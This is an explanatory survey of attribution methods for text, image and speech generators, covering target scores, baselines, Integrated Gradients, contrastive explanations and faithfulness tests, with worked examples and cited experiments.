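# Attribution methods for explaining what text, image and speech generators produce, and their limits

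## How a generator makes its output, and what an attribution score is

An attribution method takes one output of a machine-learning model and gives each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a second of audio, a numerical score for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers developed the best-known methods between about 2013 and 2017 for classifiers, which assign one label to each input, such as "goldfish" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Many of the models in wide use today are instead generators, which produce text, images or audio. People ask the same kind of question about their outputs, such as which clause of a contract led to a sentence in its summary, or which word of a prompt led to the hat on a figure in an image. The meaning of a score for a generator depends on how the generator produces its output.

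### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the input. The model then runs again on the longer input, and this repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Such models are called autoregressive because each piece of output depends on all the earlier ones. The tokens generated before a given step are called the generated prefix.

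The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes it with x for the prompt and y with a subscript for each output token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The sign ∏ multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens at each position t, given the prompt and all the tokens before that position. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. For long texts such products become very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-probability of zero means the text is certain, and more negative values mean it is less probable.

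A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network's own result is a raw score $z_i$ for each token i, known as a logit, and the software converts logits into probabilities by the rule

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. Take three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 the leader rises to 0.87, and at 2 it sinks to 0.51. Near zero the draw amounts to taking the top token every time. At ordinary settings the same prompt, run twice, often yields two different texts, and since each drawn token joins the input, a small early difference can send them far apart.

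Most language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector of numbers for each token and revise it layer by layer through attention. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as an operation in which each token weights and aggregates information from the other tokens. The model computes these weights anew for every input, and when it generates text, a mask prevents each position from using information from later ones.

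### Images, out of noise

Many image generators work by diffusion. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, sets out a standard version. In training, a program takes a real picture $x_0$ and spoils it over T small steps, each of which draws the next state from a bell-curve distribution around a slightly faded copy of the last:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = N\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

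The number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step t adds. After enough steps the picture looks like pure noise, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly. Each repetition is called a denoising step.

Without a prompt, this procedure produces a plausible picture of an arbitrary subject. A text-to-image model therefore encodes the prompt as vectors and feeds them into the denoising to guide it. The same prompt usually gives a different picture if the starting noise is different. Diffusion can also produce text. The masked-diffusion language models that Nguyen discusses fill in the positions of a sentence over several rounds, in no fixed left-to-right order. Speech and audio generators use autoregression, diffusion or a mixture of the two.

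### The attribution score

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution formally. Let f be a function that turns an input of d features into a single number. An attribution method takes f and one particular input and returns d attribution scores, one for each feature. A positive score normally means that the feature raised the output of f, and a negative score that it lowered it, although some methods report only the size of the effect.

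The single number is the target score. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the class the model chose, but a generator has no equally obvious choice. When the user supplies an output text, Captum, an open-source library from Meta, uses the text's log-probability, summed over its tokens. Other users might want to explain a single token, or the difference in score between two competing words. According to Nguyen, the target score is one of five choices that define an attribution question.

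A contribution also has to be measured against something. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that people who blame an event on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. They model that absence with a baseline, a neutral input, and suggest an all-black image for pictures and a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector for text. Miglani and colleagues recommend baselines that keep the text natural. Their sample prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to fill in his personal interests. To score the city, they replace it with Seattle. The resulting score measures the difference between Palm Coast and Seattle, which is narrower than whether the city mattered at all.

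Methods for computing the scores fall into three families, a division used in both *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). Gradient methods measure how fast the target score changes as the numbers representing a feature shift very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for all features together, but running it requires access to the network's parameters.

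Perturbation methods remove, mask or replace part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They need only inputs and outputs, so they are valuable for commercial models, whose interfaces hide gradients and attention weights. However, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that they take too much computation to be practical for generation.

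The remaining family uses weights from inside the model, mainly attention weights. These methods are intuitive and take little compute, but according to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), they do not directly measure the causal influence of input tokens on the output and can mislead. The gradient and perturbation families are more closely related than they seem, since a gradient is the limit of the change in output per unit of perturbation as the perturbation shrinks.

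### Faithful, or only convincing

Two explanations can look equally sensible when only one matches what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

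Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat-map tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, yet none of the maps would show which words the model used. So neither user satisfaction nor user performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests, because they argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Since an explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs, they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

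The usual substitute for human judgement is to change the input according to the attribution scores and measure how the model's output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two such tests for image classifiers in *RISE*. The deletion test removes the highest-scored parts of the input first and tracks how quickly the target score falls. The insertion test starts from an emptied or blurred input, restores the highest-scored parts first, and tracks how quickly the target score recovers. Each test plots the target score as a curve and measures the area under it, with a small area being better for deletion and a large one for insertion.

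In an invented text example, a prompt contains a question and three sentences about a museum: it opened in 1931 (A), it closed for repairs in 1987 (B), and entry costs nine euros (C). The question is when the museum opened, and the model has answered "In 1931." With the full prompt, that answer has a log-probability of −0.4, a probability of about 0.67. Without A, the log-probability drops to −5.2, a probability of about 0.006. The score of A by simple removal is therefore −0.4 − (−5.2) = 4.8. Without C, the log-probability is −0.5, so C scores 0.1. Without B, it is −0.3, so B scores −0.1, which means that including the second date made the answer slightly less likely.

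A deletion test on this ranking removes A, then C, then B. A bad method might rank C first, B second and A last.

| Sentences removed | Log-probability, order A, C, B | Log-probability, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One | −5.2 | −0.5 |
| Two | −5.4 | −0.4 |
| Three | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The good ranking makes the answer improbable from the first deletion, whereas the bad one does so only at the end. An insertion test would start at −6.0, with the bare question. Restoring A first would bring the figure back to −0.4, while restoring C first would bring it only to −5.9. Both tests keep the answer fixed and track only how its probability changes. Both also have known flaws. For example, an input with parts removed may resemble nothing in the model's training data.

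### A short history

The first attribution methods were developed for image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and displayed its size as a saliency map. They reasoned that a complicated function is approximately linear near any one point, and that the coefficients of a linear function show how much each input matters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used an early perturbation method, covering parts of an image to see which ones changed the classification.

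*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier. LIME makes many variants of an input by dropping random parts, records the classifier's response to each, and fits a small linear model to the responses, with more weight on variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The paper examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

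*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a base value plus a separate effect for each feature. It then proved that only one way of assigning these effects has three properties Lundberg and Lee wanted, including that the base value and the effects add up to the model's output. This assignment is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a payout among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible sets of features already present. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates the values instead of computing them exactly.

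Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients to fix a defect of plain gradients. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency map gives the input a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on it. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between input and baseline. The scores then sum exactly to the change in the target score between baseline and input, a property called completeness.

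Toolkits for generation came later. Sarti and colleagues released Inseq in 2023 because earlier work had largely overlooked generation, partly because software was lacking. In one trial, they had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "he or she is a ..." into English. The Turkish pronoun has no gender, and the model chose "she" five times. Two gradient methods tended to give the occupation word more weight when US labour statistics showed a larger imbalance between men and women in that occupation, but the correlations were modest (0.25 and 0.22). Integrated Gradients gave a correlation of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Captum's language-model interface followed later that year, with more emphasis on perturbation and on letting users define features.

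*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with four perturbation methods and six gradient methods. The library can score tokens, words or sentences, and it has built-in insertion and deletion tests. A typical attribution takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, and finishes in seconds. Poché and colleagues cite publications from 2014 to 2021 for the ten methods, so most of what the tool applies to generated text is older than today's chatbots. They also warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things.

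### What changes when the output is generated

A generated output is much longer than a classifier's label, which Schneider puts at a few dozen bits of information at most, compared with thousands to millions for a generated artefact. Sarti and colleagues describe a matrix of scores instead of a single row, with one score for each input token's influence on each output token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 give half a million scores, not counting those for the influence of the answer's tokens on one another.

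That influence exists because the model's outputs become its inputs. When the model predicts "1931" in the museum example, its input includes both the prompt and the word "In", which it has just written. Sentence A can therefore affect the date both directly and through the words the model writes before it.

Suppose the generator draws the token with probability 0.24 in the temperature example, rather than the one with probability 0.67. Attribution can explain why the token's probability was 0.24 rather than lower, but no feature of the input explains why it was drawn instead of the more likely token, because that depended on the random number generator.

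A generator's output is often one of many that would have been acceptable. A report has no single correct summary, and the museum question has several good answers, whereas a photograph of a goldfish has a correct label. If a change to the prompt made the model prefer "The museum opened in 1931", the log-probability of the exact words "In 1931" would fall sharply. A method that used this log-probability as its target score would measure a large effect, even though the content of the answer had not changed.

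## Stating the question before computing a score

The analyst decides, often by accepting a tool's default, whether the target score tracks the exact words of an answer such as "In 1931" or the date they convey. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, lists "What is the prediction?" and "What is the feature?" among the open difficulties for language models. The prediction could be one token's logit, the probability of a sequence or the correctness of an answer, and a feature could be anything from part of a word to a retrieved document. Nguyen argues that scores for a generator have no fixed meaning until the analyst settles questions like these, and proposes stating five choices, together called the Attribution Contract, alongside any set of scores.

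### The five choices

- The target score can be a logit, a probability, a log-probability or a loss.
- The parts held fixed stay in the model's input at their real values throughout the calculation. The method never varies them.
- The output explained can be one token, a passage, or a half-finished state of a diffusion model.
- The generative process is the way the model builds its output, for instance left to right or by repeated denoising.
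- The eligible features are the parts that may receive a score. They can include the prompt, the generated prefix, or even the denoising steps.

Holding a part fixed is different from not scoring it. Suppose an analyst deletes a sentence from the prompt and has the model answer again. The generated prefix receives no score, but it isn't fixed either, because the model may write a different one. This shows what the model would have written without the sentence. Rescoring the original answer with the sentence deleted shows only how probable that answer would have been, which Nguyen treats as a separate question.

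Seemingly competing methods can differ in only one of the five choices. Nguyen cites the three gradient methods in *Jacobian Scopes* as an example. One explains a particular token's logit, another the whole distribution over next tokens, and the third the model's confidence. All three use the same underlying calculation, so it makes little sense to ask which is best without specifying the purpose.

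### One translation, three questions

In Nguyen's main example, the prompt is a request for a French translation of "The dog is black", and the model outputs "Le chien est noir". All three settings below use the same model, prompt, output and method (Integrated Gradients).

| Setting | Target score | Eligible features | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
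| Prompt only | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Whole passage | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | Prompt | The translation |

In the next-token setting, most of the score goes to "Le chien est". This is correct, since those words greatly narrow down what can follow. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from will expect the answer "black", which the prompt-only setting gives. In that setting, the generated prefix still affects the prediction but receives no score.

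The whole-passage setting targets the log-probability of all four French words, which is a sum over the tokens. Integrated Gradients scores for a sum of targets also add up, so each prompt word's score is the total of its scores for "Le", "chien", "est" and "noir". "Dog" can therefore have a positive score because of its effect on "chien", even if it had no effect on "noir". A prompt word that makes one token more likely and another less likely may score near zero because the two effects cancel.

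Diffusion language models need other settings because they don't predict a next token. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which prompt words explain the final answer, what explains the partly filled text at an intermediate point, or which denoising step determined that the answer would be Paris rather than another capital. For the last question, the features to score are the denoising steps. To test the result, the analyst has to disturb a step and run the process to its end, because deleting prompt words wouldn't test the effect of a step.

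### How much the choices matter

Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, to measure the effect of changing one choice at a time. The prompts were 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model generated answers of up to 16 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, with zero vectors as the baseline.

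When every token was eligible for attribution, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution mass (the share of the total score, ignoring signs). The question received 25% and the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the markers that software puts around each turn of a conversation. Much of that was on the token that opens the sequence, which attracts attention whatever the text is about. If the template is left out, the question has 39% of the remaining mass and the prefix about 45%, which is a large share because the prefix never exceeded 15 tokens.

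Nguyen then made the prefix ineligible by giving it its real values in the baseline too, so that it never changed during the calculation. This changed the order of the prompt tokens, rather than just dividing the freed share among them. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings of prompt tokens, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63. On average, fewer than three of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. A likely reason is that the gradients for the prompt are now taken with the complete prefix always present, whereas before, the prompt and prefix moved from their baseline values to their real values together.

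The choice of target score had an effect of similar size, even when the token stayed the same. Rankings for the token's logit and its log-probability correlated at 0.57, those for logit and probability at 0.62, and those for log-probability and probability at only 0.47. This is surprising at first, because a token with a higher probability always has a higher log-probability as well. The explanation lies in the gradients. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token i, $p_i$ for its probability, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input,

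$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_i = p_i\, \nabla \log p_i$$

The gradient of an output token's logit involves only that token. The gradient of its log-probability subtracts an average of the logit gradients over the whole vocabulary, so an input word that raises every logit equally gets no credit. The gradient of its probability is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_i$. At a single input, this factor doesn't change how the input words rank. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path where $p_i$ varies, so points where the token is more probable count for more.

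These figures come from one attribution method, one model and short factual answers. The prefix's share might be quite different in a long essay, so 29% can't be taken as a general property of language models. On this model, Integrated Gradients scores also do not reliably add up to the change in the target score, although their rankings still beat random ones in most deletion tests. The experiment does show that the choices can reorder the features, which is enough to make an unlabelled heat map hard to interpret. The contract doesn't specify which choices are right, and Nguyen leaves that to depend on the analyst's purpose.

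### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a claim that appears nowhere in it. To find out why, a practitioner runs an attribution method on the invented token, scoring both the document and the summary written so far. The words just before the token get most of the score, and the document gets little. The practitioner might naturally conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model's own text caused it.

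Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores for the generated prefix as if they measured the prompt's influence. The map shows which of all the available words helped predict the next one. To learn which part of the document explains the invented fact, the practitioner has to score the document's words while holding the summary fixed up to that point. This choice matters in practice because it determines whether the diagnosis points to how the model continues its own text or to a passage in the source.

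Even the better-suited calculation misses some of the document's influence. It scores the document's contribution given the words already written, but the document may have influenced those words too. If a sentence about an election led the model to write "The mayor, who took office in", and the model then invented a year, the score for the year doesn't include the sentence's influence on the phrase before it. A low score therefore means that the document had little direct influence on the year, but the document may still have led the model to start a sentence that needed one.

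### Why this token and not that one

The question "Why did the model write this word?" is often too broad to have a useful answer. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to give the highest score to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it matters just as much for "crying" and "walking".

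Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model predicted one token instead of another, which they call the foil. The target score becomes the difference between the two tokens' outputs. For a method that erases input words, the contrastive score of word i is

$$S_i = \left[q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{\neg i})\right]$$

where a is the token the model produced, b is the foil, q is the model's output for a token, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with word i erased. Whatever helps both tokens equally cancels out. Some invented logits make the effect visible. Say that erasing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" by 4.0 and that of "crying" by 3.9. The ordinary score of "from" is 4.0, but its contrastive score is only 0.1. Similar invented figures for the other words give this table:

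| Word erased | "barking" | "barking", not "crying" | "barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

"Dog" separates barking from crying, and "stop" separates barking from walking. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern with GPT-2. A contrastive target also spares the analyst from choosing between logits and log-probabilities, a choice that changed the order of the features in Nguyen's experiment. Both tokens share the same normalising sum, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits (at temperature 1).

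To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". In this pair, "teenagers" is the word that should determine the choice. They measured how high each method ranked the deciding word, on a scale where 1 means always first. For pairs of this kind on GPT-2, a common gradient method scored 0.86 in its contrastive form but 0.50 in its ordinary form, which was worse than assigning scores at random (0.74).

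Contrast helped most when the deciding word was some distance from the prediction, and it could hurt when that word came immediately before it. For "this mouse" against "this mice", the same gradient method fell from 0.98 to 0.51 with contrast. The ordinary version did well there because it tends to favour the last word, which happened to be the right answer. The test also assumes that GPT-2's predictions in such cases depend on the words a grammarian would point to, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

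Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. The gain from contrast was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students given contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

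Contrastive targets work only if there is a sensible pair of tokens to compare, and realistic errors often lack one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on standard tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with tools. They chose to explain the earliest token at which the answer left a correct course. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked those on which at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the foil had to bring the answer back on course. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than 2.7 times as probable.

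Only about a fifth of the failures yielded such a pair, from 17% for the tasks with tools to 41% for mathematics. In three of the four tests, input scores alone gave a recognisable reason for most of the analysed errors. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma in that model, but it clearly did in a larger one. Many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. In one, the model continued "1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1 when computing 1.0175 to the power of 20, and it is hard to see which word of the prompt could have caused the error.

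### Turning a whole text into one number

Explaining a whole summary requires a target that covers more than one token. When the model's probabilities are available, the target is usually the log-probability of the complete text. Some tools add up the tokens' log-probabilities, while others average them. For a fixed output, this choice doesn't change how the attribution scores rank, because averaging divides them all by the same length, but it matters when comparing scores across outputs of different lengths.

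Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build a score for each prompt token from this target:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{-i})}$$

Here y is the response, x is the prompt, and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with token i unknown, so that any token in the vocabulary might fill its position. The denominator is the average probability of the response over those tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each given the rest of the prompt. The score therefore compares a token with everything that could plausibly have stood in its place, whereas replacing Palm Coast with Seattle compares one city with only one other.

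Many commercial models return only text, so nobody outside the company can compute such probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) address this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* with a framework called MExGen, which removes parts of the input, has the model write a new output each time, and measures how similar the new output is to the original. They call a function that turns an output into a number a scalarizer. In their example, the model is asked where Beyoncé was born and originally answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, it replies that the answer is not in the context, which gets a similarity score of 0.01. With only the words "and raised" removed, it replies that she was born in Houston, which gets 0.4.

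The second figure shows that a scalarizer's score can fall when only the wording changes. The shorter reply answers the question just as well but loses more than half of the similarity, so "raised" will look important. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the answer or the wording.

MExGen offers several ways to measure how close a new output is to the original. Two compare numerical representations of meaning, either for the whole text or token by token (a measure called BERTScore). Two more use a separate language model to compute how probable the original output would be given the new one. Another uses a model trained to detect whether one text logically follows from another. In the museum example, a measure based on meaning should treat "The museum opened in 1931" as nearly the same answer as "In 1931", whereas log-probability did not. But it might also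 score "In 1987" as close to the original because the wording is so similar, and the test of whether one text follows from another is better suited to catching the wrong date.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the text-based scalarizers mostly agreed with one another but only moderately with log-probability. Their rankings had correlations with the log-probability ranking of 0.43 to 0.58 on news summaries and 0.44 to 0.47 on question answering. This may be partly because log-probability rescores the original output, while the other measures score a newly generated one. If removing an input sentence makes the original output less likely but still leaves it the model's first choice, only log-probability will change.

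Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings held up well on every measure they used to check them. Where it is unavailable, they consider the choice less clear, though BERTScore came closest to reproducing the log-probability results. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore better explained how the model had produced a summary, against 35% for log-probability. These answers reflect how convincing the explanations look, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are not a reason to prefer BERTScore when log-probabilities are available.

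Another method, from *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, lets the user pick which output sentences to explain. It trains a separate network on a model's past prompts and responses to judge which prompt sentences fit which output sentences. Once trained, the network needs no new outputs from the model. The paper describes the result as observational rather than causal, so a high score only suggests that a prompt sentence influenced the output. Removing that sentence and running the model again is one way to test this.

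### Choosing for three common cases

For a hallucinated fact in a summary, the output to explain is the invented name or number, since most of the summary may be correct. If the document contains the correct value, the best target is the difference in score between the invented token and the correct one. Otherwise, the target is the log-probability of the invented words. The eligible features are the sentences of the document, while the instruction, the template and the summary up to the error stay fixed. A second run with the earlier part of the summary eligible shows whether the model was also relying on what it had already written. The maps from the two runs need separate labels because they measure the influence of different text.

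When a reply is harmful, the aim is usually to find what in the input caused it. The system prompt should be eligible for attribution here, even though Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that system prompts are usually irrelevant and can be excluded. The user's messages and any retrieved documents should be eligible too, since an instruction hidden in any of these could be the cause. Only the template stays fixed. The log-probability of the whole reply is a reasonable target, but it mixes the decision to comply with every later choice of words. A contrast between the reply's opening token and the opening of a refusal isolates that decision, provided that the model does go on to refuse when given the refusal's opening. If only text is available, a separate classifier's rating of how harmful each new reply is would be a better target than similarity to the original reply, because a differently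 worded reply can be just as harmful.

For a mistranslation, the natural target is the wrong word minus the right one, and the eligible features depend on the kind of mistake. If the model had written "blanc" for "black", the source sentence would be eligible and the French prefix fixed, as in Nguyen's prompt-only setting. For errors of agreement or formality, the prefix needs to be eligible too. In an example from Yin and Neubig, a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continued with the formal "votre". An ordinary explanation gave weight only to English words, which cannot explain the formality because English uses "your" in both registers. The contrast with the informal "ton" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez". If the translation was meant for a friend, the error therefore began at "Vous". The analyst should move the target back to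 that word, with "Tu" as the foil, and make the source sentence and any instruction about tone eligible.

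## Scoring the prompt with gradients and attention weights

Once the target is chosen, the scores can come from derivatives of the model's output or from its attention weights. Most of these methods need only a few extra computations. Suppose the target is the token "1931" in the museum answer "In 1931", and f is its logit. The scores leave out any influence the prompt had on "1931" through the word "In".

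### Gradients and gradient times input

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, unlike a word such as "opened", so the gradient contains a separate derivative for each of them.

The analyst then has thousands of derivatives per token and needs a single score. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. *Jacobian Scopes* proves that this length measures the most that a tiny shift of fixed size in the embedding could change the target. A length is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that raised the logit from tokens that lowered it.

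Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, so the score can be positive or negative. If f were linear, the score would equal the drop in f from setting the token's embedding to zero. By default, the library from Poché and colleagues uses this version, with the logit rather than the probability as the target.

Gradient length and gradient times input, the two ways of reducing a vector to one number, can disagree completely. For example, if a token's embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, with derivatives 0.5 and 1, the length of the gradient is about 1.12, but gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The token would look influential by the first measure and irrelevant by the second.

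### Integrated Gradients

Both versions fail where the model's response has levelled off, which is the defect Integrated Gradients was designed to fix. For example, f(x) = min(1, 2x) reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 1, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce f from 1 to 0.

With $x_0$ for the baseline and x for the real input, the Integrated Gradients score is:

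$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside f moves in a straight line from baseline to input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1, and multiplying by the distance 1 − 0 gives a score of 1. This equals f(1) − f(0), as completeness requires:

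$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

For text, i runs over the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. This sum preserves completeness, but the length of the vector of those scores would not.

Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, each requiring another gradient computation. With five evenly spaced steps ending at the input, the example's gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. The shortfall from 1 is the residual, the part of the change that the scores do not account for. For a smooth function, the residual shrinks as the number of steps increases.

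### The baseline and the path

If the baseline in the example is 0.5 instead of 0, the score drops from 1 to 0, because f is already 1 at the start of the line. Completeness holds in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to choose between the baselines.

The scores also depend on the path along which the gradients are integrated. Let f be the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, each input scores 0.5. If the first input goes all the way to 1 before the second moves, the first scores 0, because changing it has no effect while the second is still 0, and the second scores 1. In both cases the scores add up to 1, the total change in f.

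The baseline is usually a set of zero vectors. The points between it and the embedding of "opened" match no real token, so the model was never trained on them, and gradients there may reflect behaviour that never occurs with real text. Nguyen cites two variants, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, which follow other paths and produce different scores.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Integrated Gradients was clearly better than the simpler gradient times input in one of 12 tests, clearly worse in six and about level in five. The tests paired each of six small models with two datasets, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell when zeros replaced the highest-scored tokens. With Llama 3.2 3B on a word-prediction task, Integrated Gradients scored 0.69, against 1.12 for gradient times input.

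### When the scores do not add up

Completeness assumes that f changes smoothly along the path, but some language models contain abrupt switches. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings move from baseline to input, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. Suppose that f is 0 on the first half of the path, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The gradient is zero at every step, so Integrated Gradients gives a total of 0, however many steps it takes, instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

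Nguyen measured this effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier experiment, using 60 questions. When the router selected experts anew at each step, the median residual was 56% of the change in the target score with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. A residual can exceed 100% when the approximation overshoots. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those used for the real input, the median fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Fixing them reduced the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200. The same code recovered exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to be the cause.

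Freezing also has a drawback, because the scores then describe a model that uses the same experts whatever the input. That may be acceptable, since most points on the path are artificial anyway. But if a word mattered mainly because it made the router choose a different expert, the scores leave out that effect.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. It fills in text positions in an order determined during generation, and the attribution run replays this order. More steps generally reduced the residual. In the base version, it fell from 88% with 8 steps to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. In the version trained to follow instructions, it reached 13% with 2,048 steps, with small rises along the way. Steerling-8B also differs from the other model in size, training and architecture, so this comparison can't show that diffusion caused the difference in results.

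A ranking can still be useful when the residual is large. On OLMoE, the Integrated Gradients ranking beat random rankings for 91% of target tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, and its performance was only weakly correlated with the size of the residual (−0.26 and −0.22). But a large residual does rule out statements such as "this sentence accounts for 40% of the logit", because they require scores that add up.

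### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights are easy to display, but they only partly determine a word's influence. At each layer, a token receives a weighted sum of value vectors, which carry information from the tokens before it. Suppose two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors, before weighting, would raise the target logit by 0.1 and 5 respectively. The first word then contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, so the word with the lower weight contributes more.

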